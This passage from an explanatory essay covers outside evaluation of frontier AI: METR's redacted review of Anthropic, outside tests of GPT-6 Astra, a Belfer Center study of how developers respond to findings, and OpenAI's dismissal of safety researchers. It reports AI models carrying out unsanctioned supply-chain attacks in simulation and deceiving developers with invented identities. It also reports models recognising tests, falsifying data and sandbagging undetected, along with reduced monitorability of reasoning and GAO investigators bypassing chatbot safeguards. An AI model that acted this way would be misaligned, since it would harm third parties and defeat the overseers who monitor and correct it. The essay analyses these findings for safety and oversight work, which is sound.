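METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic cut the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check one of METR's most alarming findings.

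These redactions were much more substantial than OpenAI's in the Hugging Face investigation. METR wrote that some of Anthropic's were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish gave a longer defence on X, which ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right decision, and said the company was still weighing it.

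The safety argument is serious. A competitor that learned which parts of its research to hand over to AI, and how, might save months of trial and error. But Anthropic would have wanted to hide the same details for purely commercial reasons, so we can't infer its motives from the redactions. The argument also applies only to publication, because Anthropic could show the full report to a government body bound to secrecy without helping any rival. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see it and use a subpoena to get it. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but thinks they were worth accepting to get the report.

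METR said the public now had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal. Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That is possible, but METR also wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. NDTV reports that METR's team also had some internal disagreements, although the group as a whole believed the rate had doubled. Publishing the full report might therefore have led to more argument about the number rather than more confidence in it.

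### How far readers can rely on METR

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and has not simply endorsed them. The first report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, which agreed with the assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

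Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and sent a revised draft to METR on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both versions and said it would publish an updated review if changes in the final public text affected its opinion. In May it criticised the survey of 16 employees and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. According to its list of updates, METR published another review on 20 October, covering the August report's section on misalignment.

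METR has agreed with Anthropic about the level of danger at least twice, in 2025 and for the models of July 2026, and has repeatedly criticized the evidence or the way Anthropic presented it. If METR had wanted only to please Anthropic, it probably would not have announced that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey. But these criticisms were also fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, since none of them meant that a model was too dangerous to use.

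METR explains in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, though it accepts model access and free tokens from developers. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it can't see the scores of unreleased models again without another invitation.

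Anthropic also influenced what METR saw during the eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 key staff on a broad list of agreed subjects that left out the most sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR would have found relevant. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected and analysed data and commented on the results. METR had good reason to use them, because it considered them the company's best-informed people on the subject. But their involvement means that METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's 1.7 are not independent measurements. Both figures come from Anthropic's index and data, and a flaw in either would have biased both figures in the same direction.

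McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the later arrangement to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, but that it showed why such evaluators were a good idea.

METR's conclusion is also more credible because its team did not expect it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They might have overreacted to confidential data they were seeing for the first time, but they were not trying to find a doubling.

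## Outside tests before the release of GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five days and that the assessment had a reduced scope. As a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside assessors, SecureBio helped write a standard, AEF-1, which advises that evaluators often need at least 20 days. By comparison, METR had about eleven weeks to study Anthropic's research.

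Other testers were in a similar position. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could read the model's written reasoning at scale on only two of them. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5, an earlier and less capable model, from April 2 to 9, which included six weekdays, so it had less time with Astra. OpenAI stated Apollo's testing period in the card but not SecureBio's, so readers of the card alone could not have known that SecureBio's assessment was cut short.

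A longer test might not have delayed the release much. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that Astra might have reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks. A test of 20 business days starting the following Monday would have ended on 4 September, one day after the actual release. OpenAI may not have had a nearly finished version to share that early, and testing an unfinished one is less informative. But OpenAI chose both the release date and the day outsiders could start testing.

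Four days is enough time for automated tests. A computer can run a few hundred exam questions in hours, and SecureBio already had its tests ready from earlier models. Experts need more time to read long answers, try unplanned requests and follow up anything strange, so a short deadline limits this work first.

### What the AEF-1 standard covers

AEF-1 covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio has published how it applies each part.

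SecureBio asks for access to a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, with its tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety training or filters, which shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. SecureBio has to state in its reports which versions it tested and for how long, and whether it considers that access insufficient.

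SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and does other assessments for free. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts payment that depends on the result. It is less dependent on any one developer's money because it also has income from a US government evaluation contract and from a consortium that will spend three years monitoring biological and other weapons risks for the European Commission.

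SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio kept control of the method. SecureBio also withholds some questions from everyone outside the organisation and gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't train a model to pass the tests.

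SecureBio's terms for publication are better than the ones METR accepted from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that reads a draft can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but has no right to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also withholds material that would help someone build a weapon, and tells readers whether any removals affect its conclusions.

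Evaluators wrote AEF-1, and they benefit from rules that call for longer and deeper access. Still, 20 business days is a modest request for a product that OpenAI itself considered unusually dangerous. The larger weakness is that an evaluator can adopt the standard but can't make a developer follow it. SecureBio could have refused to test Astra in four days, but then the public would have had no assessment from it. It did the work and disclosed the shortfall. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when they are.

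### SecureBio's results and OpenAI's

OpenAI and SecureBio both ran SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test on Astra, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI now uses the strict format that SecureBio recommends instead of the easier one that hid o3's progress in 2025. Outside testers can evidently improve a developer's own assessment even when they have little time to do their own.

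Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's run and 57.8% in SecureBio's, while the average for 36 human virologists was 22.1%. The two scores look almost identical, but they treat refusals differently. A model that declines to answer a dangerous question may know the answer, so counting the refusal as a mistake understates its ability. OpenAI therefore also reported an upper limit of 63.1%, which counts every refusal as correct. SecureBio excluded refused questions altogether. The gap between OpenAI's two figures implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions, so SecureBio's method would have turned OpenAI's result into:

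0.558 / (1 − 0.073) ≈ 60%

The same set of answers can therefore produce a score of 56%, 60% or 63%. All three are far above OpenAI's warning level of 31%, but the choice of scoring method matters more on other tests. On 60 questions about practical know-how for making biological weapons, the warning level was 80%. Astra scored below it, at 63%, if refusals count as wrong, and above it, at 90%, if they count as right.

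The results for safeguards differed more. OpenAI found that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests and 97% of those with both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on its own list of requests that a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them and answered the rest at least in part. Those answers were not necessarily dangerous, and the two organisations may disagree about which requests a model should refuse. They agreed that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 66.2% of the requests on SecureBio's list, and that Astra refused harmless questions slightly more often.

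OpenAI concluded that Astra could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, but could not help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. It based the second conclusion on four tests, three of them new, which involved tasks such as predicting how changes to a protein would affect its function. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. OpenAI set the thresholds itself, with advice from outside experts, and acknowledged that those for the three new tests were difficult to set.

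SecureBio's findings on design were more mixed. Versions of Astra were the first models it had tested that could generate usable protein designs within its limits on time and computing. One version also produced the first answer to get full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, although SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would work reliably. Neither result shows that OpenAI was wrong, since designing a protein is much easier than designing a pathogen. But both results concern the kind of ability that OpenAI's second conclusion depends on, and OpenAI alone decided how much weight to give them.

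In cybersecurity, OpenAI's own tests produced a more alarming result than those of Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system without hints. Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12. It broke into the operating system core in less than 12 hours. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 real-world hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

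OpenAI let Astra run as many as 64 helper agents at once, which may explain some of the difference. Irregular's findings alone would have made a weaker case for OpenAI's "Critical" label. A developer that searches hard can find dangers that outsiders miss, so an outsider's verdict is not always the stricter one. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular thanked OpenAI for the depth of testing it had allowed. The thanks may be deserved, but OpenAI also decides how deep the next test can go.

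The least informative outside results in the card come from four private organisations that tried to defeat Astra's safeguards. They found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI did not name them, so readers cannot judge how skilled they were.

### The UK institute's simulated attacks

UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack outsiders on its own initiative. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet and everyone on it, so no real system was at risk.

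Astra sometimes tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project unrelated to its task. It invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder corrupts software that the real target relies on. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

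OpenAI's own tests gave a much better impression of Astra. In one, OpenAI gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra was "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol".

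On 28 September UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than OpenAI's previous models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off. Astra's rate is higher than the 12% in OpenAI's card, presumably because UK AISI used different scenarios or counted differently.

To its credit, OpenAI included UK AISI's account of the attacks in its card on the day of the release. But the card gave no rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, so readers did not learn until 25 days later that the new model had done worse.

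Both sets of results may be accurate. Astra may have learned in training not to tamper with the systems that run a test, without learning to leave other people's software alone. It is also better at hacking, so it may complete attacks that Sol would start and abandon. In either case, "better aligned" would be too broad, because Astra's behaviour improved on OpenAI's tests and got worse on at least one that OpenAI had not designed.

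UK AISI and OpenAI also both found a large and worrying increase in Astra's control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI reported near the top of its card. Developers monitor models partly by reading this reasoning, which works less well if a model can control what it writes or doesn't need to write anything. UK AISI found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes. UK AISI did not have time to test whether Astra could use these abilities to escape monitoring during long tasks.

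There is no public sign that any of this changed the release. OpenAI added monitoring of customers' use of Astra, but modelled it on a system it already ran internally. It cited its own alignment tests to explain why it was confident enough to go ahead despite the decline in monitoring. It released the model while UK AISI was still investigating how far Astra's belief that it was in a simulation had influenced the attacks.

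### What government testers add

Taxpayers fund UK AISI, so it needs no fees from the companies it tests. It can therefore publish findings that embarrass a developer, as it did in September, without risking its own income. Its staff can hold security clearances, which lets them compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about real attackers, and it works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. A private evaluator would find it hard to get those clearances or that working relationship.

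UK AISI has no power to demand a model or delay a release. It has described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, and a developer that disliked its findings could offer less time or access for the next model. A government may also have mixed motives, because ministers want investment from the same companies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links institutes in nine countries and the European Union, used to have "AI Safety Institutes" in its name. In guidance for third-party evaluators published in July, it presents their work as a way to support "trusted adoption" of AI. An institute that wants people to adopt AI can still test strictly, but it has some reason to prefer reassuring results.

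Government testers can also cause harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in one of the institute's routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters to see what they could do. A later UK AISI post identified the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the action as a supply-chain attack. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar mistakes, so secure testing is evidently difficult for everyone. More outside testing also means more places where an accident can happen.

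The role of the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in testing Astra is mostly undocumented. OpenAI's card has two sections on UK AISI's tests and none on any by CAISI. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names CAISI among the organisations OpenAI works with on biosecurity, but does not connect that work to Astra. CAISI may have tested the model and kept the results secret, which would be understandable for an agency concerned with national security but would leave the public unable to tell whether it had run any tests.

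CAISI publishes some assessments. It and UK AISI, which both had other names at the time, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. The institutes could test Kimi K3 without its developer's permission because anyone can download it, but they need permission to test unreleased American models, for which an early warning would be most useful.

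### Testing by rivals

A competing developer has the staff, computing power and private tests that most outsiders lack. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept them from making things up but also made them less useful.

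The exchange covered models that were already on sale, so it couldn't have delayed a release. The incentives were also mixed. A company gains if its rival looks dangerous, which should make it search hard for problems, but it may go easy if the rival is about to publish a report on the first company's models. Neither company seems to have behaved badly in 2025. An exchange before release would be more useful but much harder to arrange, because each company would be showing an unfinished product to its closest competitor.

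OpenAI and Anthropic called their exchange a pilot. OpenAI's card for Astra names UK AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan, which tests how easily hidden instructions can hijack a model. The card names no rival developer and does not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic have repeated the exchange.

### How well a test predicts behaviour in use

Even an assessor with unlimited access would face limits that no contract can remove. One of them is rarity. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of tasks, the chance of seeing no harm in n test runs is:

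P(no harm seen) = (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1 of every 10,000 runs, on average. A test of 500 runs would miss the problem about 95% of the time, and an assessor would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Customers could give a popular model a million tasks in a day, which would produce about 100 harmful actions. Assessors are more likely to catch such a rare problem if they have longer access to the model and a larger computing budget.

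More runs don't help if the test differs from real use. OpenAI found that one of its biology tests contained a label that gave away part of the answer, and retired the test. In a hacking test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by remembering a different flaw in the same software. It got full marks on that test, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated. Such errors can make a model look more capable than it is, while a test that fails to draw out its full ability makes it look less capable.

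A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned this possibility in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, and in 51% at the highest setting. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of testing and Apollo had so little time. That conclusion applies to OpenAI's own tests as well.

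OpenAI tried to deal with this problem when it replayed its employees' coding tasks, by removing every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that Astra's improvement was not just a result of behaving better when it suspected a test. But the method only catches suspicions that a model writes down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol did.

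Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra often suspected that UK AISI's simulated internet was fake, and sometimes correctly identified details that showed it was. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody will be hurt, the 12% rate overstates the danger. However, UK AISI pointed out that other companies' models had taken real, unauthorised actions after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated. A model that attacks whenever it thinks its surroundings are fake would be dangerous if it made the same mistake.

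A model could also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this unprompted, but it concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did. SecureBio would have had less chance of catching it in four days.

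On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised its card to say more clearly that seeing no failures in these tests does not prove that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

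## Whether companies act on what outsiders find

UK AISI told OpenAI before the release of GPT-6 Astra that the model sometimes attacked other people's software, and OpenAI released it on schedule. One case is weak evidence of what developers usually do with such findings. On 18 November 2026 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard's Kennedy School, published a count of many cases, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors.

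### How the study counted responses

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from these reports and classed 211 of them as adverse. An adverse finding had to rest on evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these adverse findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

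They then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response had to be a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to attribute it explicitly. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%).

Governments did little more. The study found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, and only one case involved binding action. This is a harsh measure of influence on policy, because legislators rarely act on a single test result, and a law may be heavily influenced by many evaluations without naming any of them.

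Using the developers' own frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard was a good choice, since a company can't easily dismiss a danger listed in its own policy. But the frameworks are vague, as the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think showed, so the researchers still had to judge what counted, as well as whether each response was proportionate. Casper, Brundage and colleagues had earlier written *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for much stronger outside scrutiny of AI companies, so Casper probably didn't begin the count as a neutral party. Setting the criteria in advance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

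Errors of judgment would have to be very common to reverse the result. If the researchers had missed or wrongly rejected 20 responses, the share of findings without one would fall from 86% to 75%. It would drop below half only if they had made this mistake 65 times. Overstated risks would change the result even less. If 20 of the findings without a response were too minor to need one, removing them would lower the share only to 84%.

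### What the 86% can and cannot show

A fix that the company never announced looks the same in this study as no fix at all. The documented rate is the product of two unknown rates:

share documented = share acted on × share of those actions that the company documents

The 14% that the study observed could come from developers that mostly ignore outsiders, acting on 20% of the findings and documenting 70% of those actions. It could also come from developers that act on 90% of the findings but document only about 16% of those actions.

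Companies have ordinary reasons to keep quiet about a fix. Announcing one concedes that the earlier product was unsafe, which may be used against the company in a lawsuit, and describing it in detail may help attackers get around it. Crediting an outsider would also be misleading if several teams inside the company had noticed the same fault. But developers like to advertise their safety work, and a fix prompted by a respected evaluator makes good publicity. Silence is therefore some evidence of inaction, although I don't think anyone can say how much.

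The definition also leaves out some influence. For example, OpenAI's switch to SecureBio's stricter virology format would not count, because a better test is not a mitigation. A company that investigates a finding and rejects it for good reasons would also have no mitigation to report. And the study appeared only about three months after the last evaluation reports it covers, which is a short time to retrain a model.

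Some findings never reach a public report. An evaluator with early access may tell the developer about a fault in private, and the developer may fix it before anyone publishes. The study would miss that success, as well as any failure the developer kept secret, and nobody knows which is more common. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes "exit clauses", which let a developer stop an assessor from publishing adverse findings, so that the public learns only that a review took place.

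The study is right to conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outsiders' findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. That is much weaker than a claim that companies ignore 86% of serious findings. But the conclusion is still damaging to the companies, because they control the missing evidence. A developer that had fixed most of these faults could publish a list of the fixes without the technical details.

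### Two findings and what followed

In April 2026 OpenAI said it had dealt with a fault in the safeguards of GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI reported that outside testers had checked the version it was about to launch, and that this version blocked every serious cyber "jailbreak" (a way of getting round the safeguards) they had verified. But UK AISI could not properly run the tests it needed to confirm that the final version worked.

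Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is slightly unfair, since OpenAI said that outsiders had tested the fix. But OpenAI organised those tests and reported the results itself, so they are weaker evidence than a retest by UK AISI would have been. The Belfer Center study measures whether a company documented a mitigation, which is easier than showing that it worked, so the 25 documented responses did not necessarily solve the problems.

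None of the developers appears to have replied to the study in public. Their answers to another investigation, released the same day, suggest how they might reply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests at first, but the investigators got around the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to produce plans that GAO judged largely viable.

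GAO included the companies' written responses in its report, and some of their objections were good. Anthropic pointed out that the tests had too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between chatbots, and GAO agreed. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work. The missing comparison is important because a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added.

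All four companies said they had been strengthening their safeguards. OpenAI also ran GPT-6 Astra on the requests behind 325 of the responses, and the model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. This is useful evidence, but GAO did not verify it. Most of the companies' replies would probably fail the Belfer Center test, because a general statement that safeguards have improved does not identify a mitigation or connect it to the finding. The Belfer Center study ended too early to include this case.

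An OpenAI spokesperson also said GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Google made a similar point about its models. A developer can say this about almost any finding, since it often releases a new model before an outsider has finished writing about the old one. The new model may well be safer, but someone has to run the test again to find out.

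GAO's investigators had trouble telling whether the companies had reacted, even while using the chatbots themselves. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether these were safety measures or errors. Someone reading only public documents would have even less chance of detecting a response that a company did not announce.

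### Following a finding until the fault is fixed

Patricia Paskov, who directs standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described the ideal process to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before a developer decides on a release, but a developer can stop after the first test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also found that evaluators have a lopsided relationship with the companies and that no uniform rules govern their work.

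Kalkar and colleagues propose that the developer document what it did about each finding, and why, and submit this to both the assessor and a public body that oversees assessors. The assessor would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check for regressions, which are faults that appear or return when engineers change something else. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full findings. A business that uses the model would receive only the findings about its own use, to protect the developer's trade secrets.

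A developer can currently thank an evaluator without saying whether it will act on the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt, who is responsible for each and when the work should be finished, then report regularly on progress. Assessors could recommend a deadline for repairs and later check the repairs. Naming a person and a date would make a broken promise much easier to notice.

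Ordinary users and independent researchers also find flaws, usually without a contract with the developer. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal to let them report flaws and track whether and how developers address them. The proposal borrows from "white-hat" hacking, in which people look for security holes in order to report them. Such a shared public record would also have given Casper and his co-authors a much better source than company announcements.

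### The powers that oversight bodies have

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, modelled on those sectors. With these in place, an assessor could examine a faulty model without relying on the developer's goodwill. The developer would have to answer the findings and repair the fault, and someone else would confirm the repair and check later that it had lasted. Currently, AI evaluators mostly have to negotiate for each of these.

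The comparison is somewhat unequal, because many of the bodies in those industries are regulators. By law, a drug regulator can refuse to approve a product and a nuclear regulator can close a reactor. METR and SecureBio are closer to private laboratories, and nobody has given them such powers or asked them to decide whether a product may be sold. That is a gap in the law, and the evaluators are not to blame for it.

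AI tests predict how a system will behave in real use less reliably than many tests in older industries predict how their products will perform. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the uncertainty grows as evaluators move from single models to groups of interacting agents. If every adverse finding automatically blocked a release, bad tests would delay some harmless products.

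A duty to answer would burden developers much less than a duty to repair, and it would work even when the finding was wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, cannot order anyone to fix anything, but the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to give a formal written reply to its recommendations within 90 days. A similar rule for AI would let a developer reject a weak finding, as Anthropic partly did with GAO's, as long as it gave its reasons publicly. It would also have settled much of the uncertainty about the 154 findings.

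### Who should have to prove what

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think better follow-up on outsiders' findings would not be enough, because a developer could still go ahead unless somebody showed that a particular system was dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on the public. The campaigners argue that a developer should instead have to show that its research is safe before continuing, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and disagree widely about how likely that is.

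The burden of proof matters most when the tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology tests were. After such a result, a developer can release the system if the public has to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe.

The critics also think that evaluators have drawn money and talented people away from the campaign for binding laws, and avoid criticising companies for fear of losing access. They have some support from the evaluators themselves. Apollo Research, in explaining how its work reduces risk, assumes that regulations will require outside audits and action on worrying results. METR's chief executive said in an interview that she would not describe its work up to then as meaningful oversight. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is less hostile to evaluation, but warns that a badly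 designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators can't easily require a test that nobody knows how to run. Once evaluators have workable methods, a law only has to make their work compulsory. This has begun to happen. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits. Defenders add that evidence of danger helps persuade legislators that a new law is needed. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* similarly describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are.

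The Belfer Center study found a single binding action, which is a small result for more than three years of this strategy, though the study would miss laws that drew on evaluations in general. The critics' alternative is to require proof that a frontier model is safe, which amounts to a ban if nobody can provide that proof. UK AISI says its own tests are not comprehensive and do not aim to designate any system as safe. Some critics want a ban, but people who think the danger is smaller will not accept one.

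A narrower reversal of the burden of proof would be easier to defend. Once an outsider has found a serious fault in a model, the developer could be required to show that it has fixed the fault, or that the finding was mistaken, before releasing the model or continuing to sell it. Outsiders would still have to find the fault, but they would no longer have to prove that it was still there.

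## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On or around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after an inquiry into a suspected leak. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers say its stated reasons were a pretext. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Outside assessors depend on a company's staff to explain its records, point out missing data and mention problems that nobody has written down.

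### The researchers and their concerns

Korbak studied how well people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, tested models for misalignment and had been a founding member of Apollo Research. Jasmine Wang led a team at UK AISI before returning to OpenAI in 2025, where she co-led its work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The three researchers wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter after being dismissed, that Wang also coined the term "pacing", which the July staff letter made famous.

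Before joining OpenAI, the three had worked on a paper arguing that developers should preserve the chain of thought to help catch misbehaviour. In 2026 they worried about new model designs that could do more reasoning internally and write less of it down. They had some reason to worry, since tests showed that GPT-6 Astra could solve much harder problems than its predecessor without writing out any reasoning.

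*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

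Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access for its investigation. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation, so he was both an authorised investigator and a campaigner on a question involving OpenAI's most closely guarded designs.

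### From a leak to the dismissals

On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began an inquiry into the leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

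On 8 October they published their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with those elsewhere. They also urged OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

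### The two accounts

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. In their open letter, the researchers say they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals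 in open letter*.

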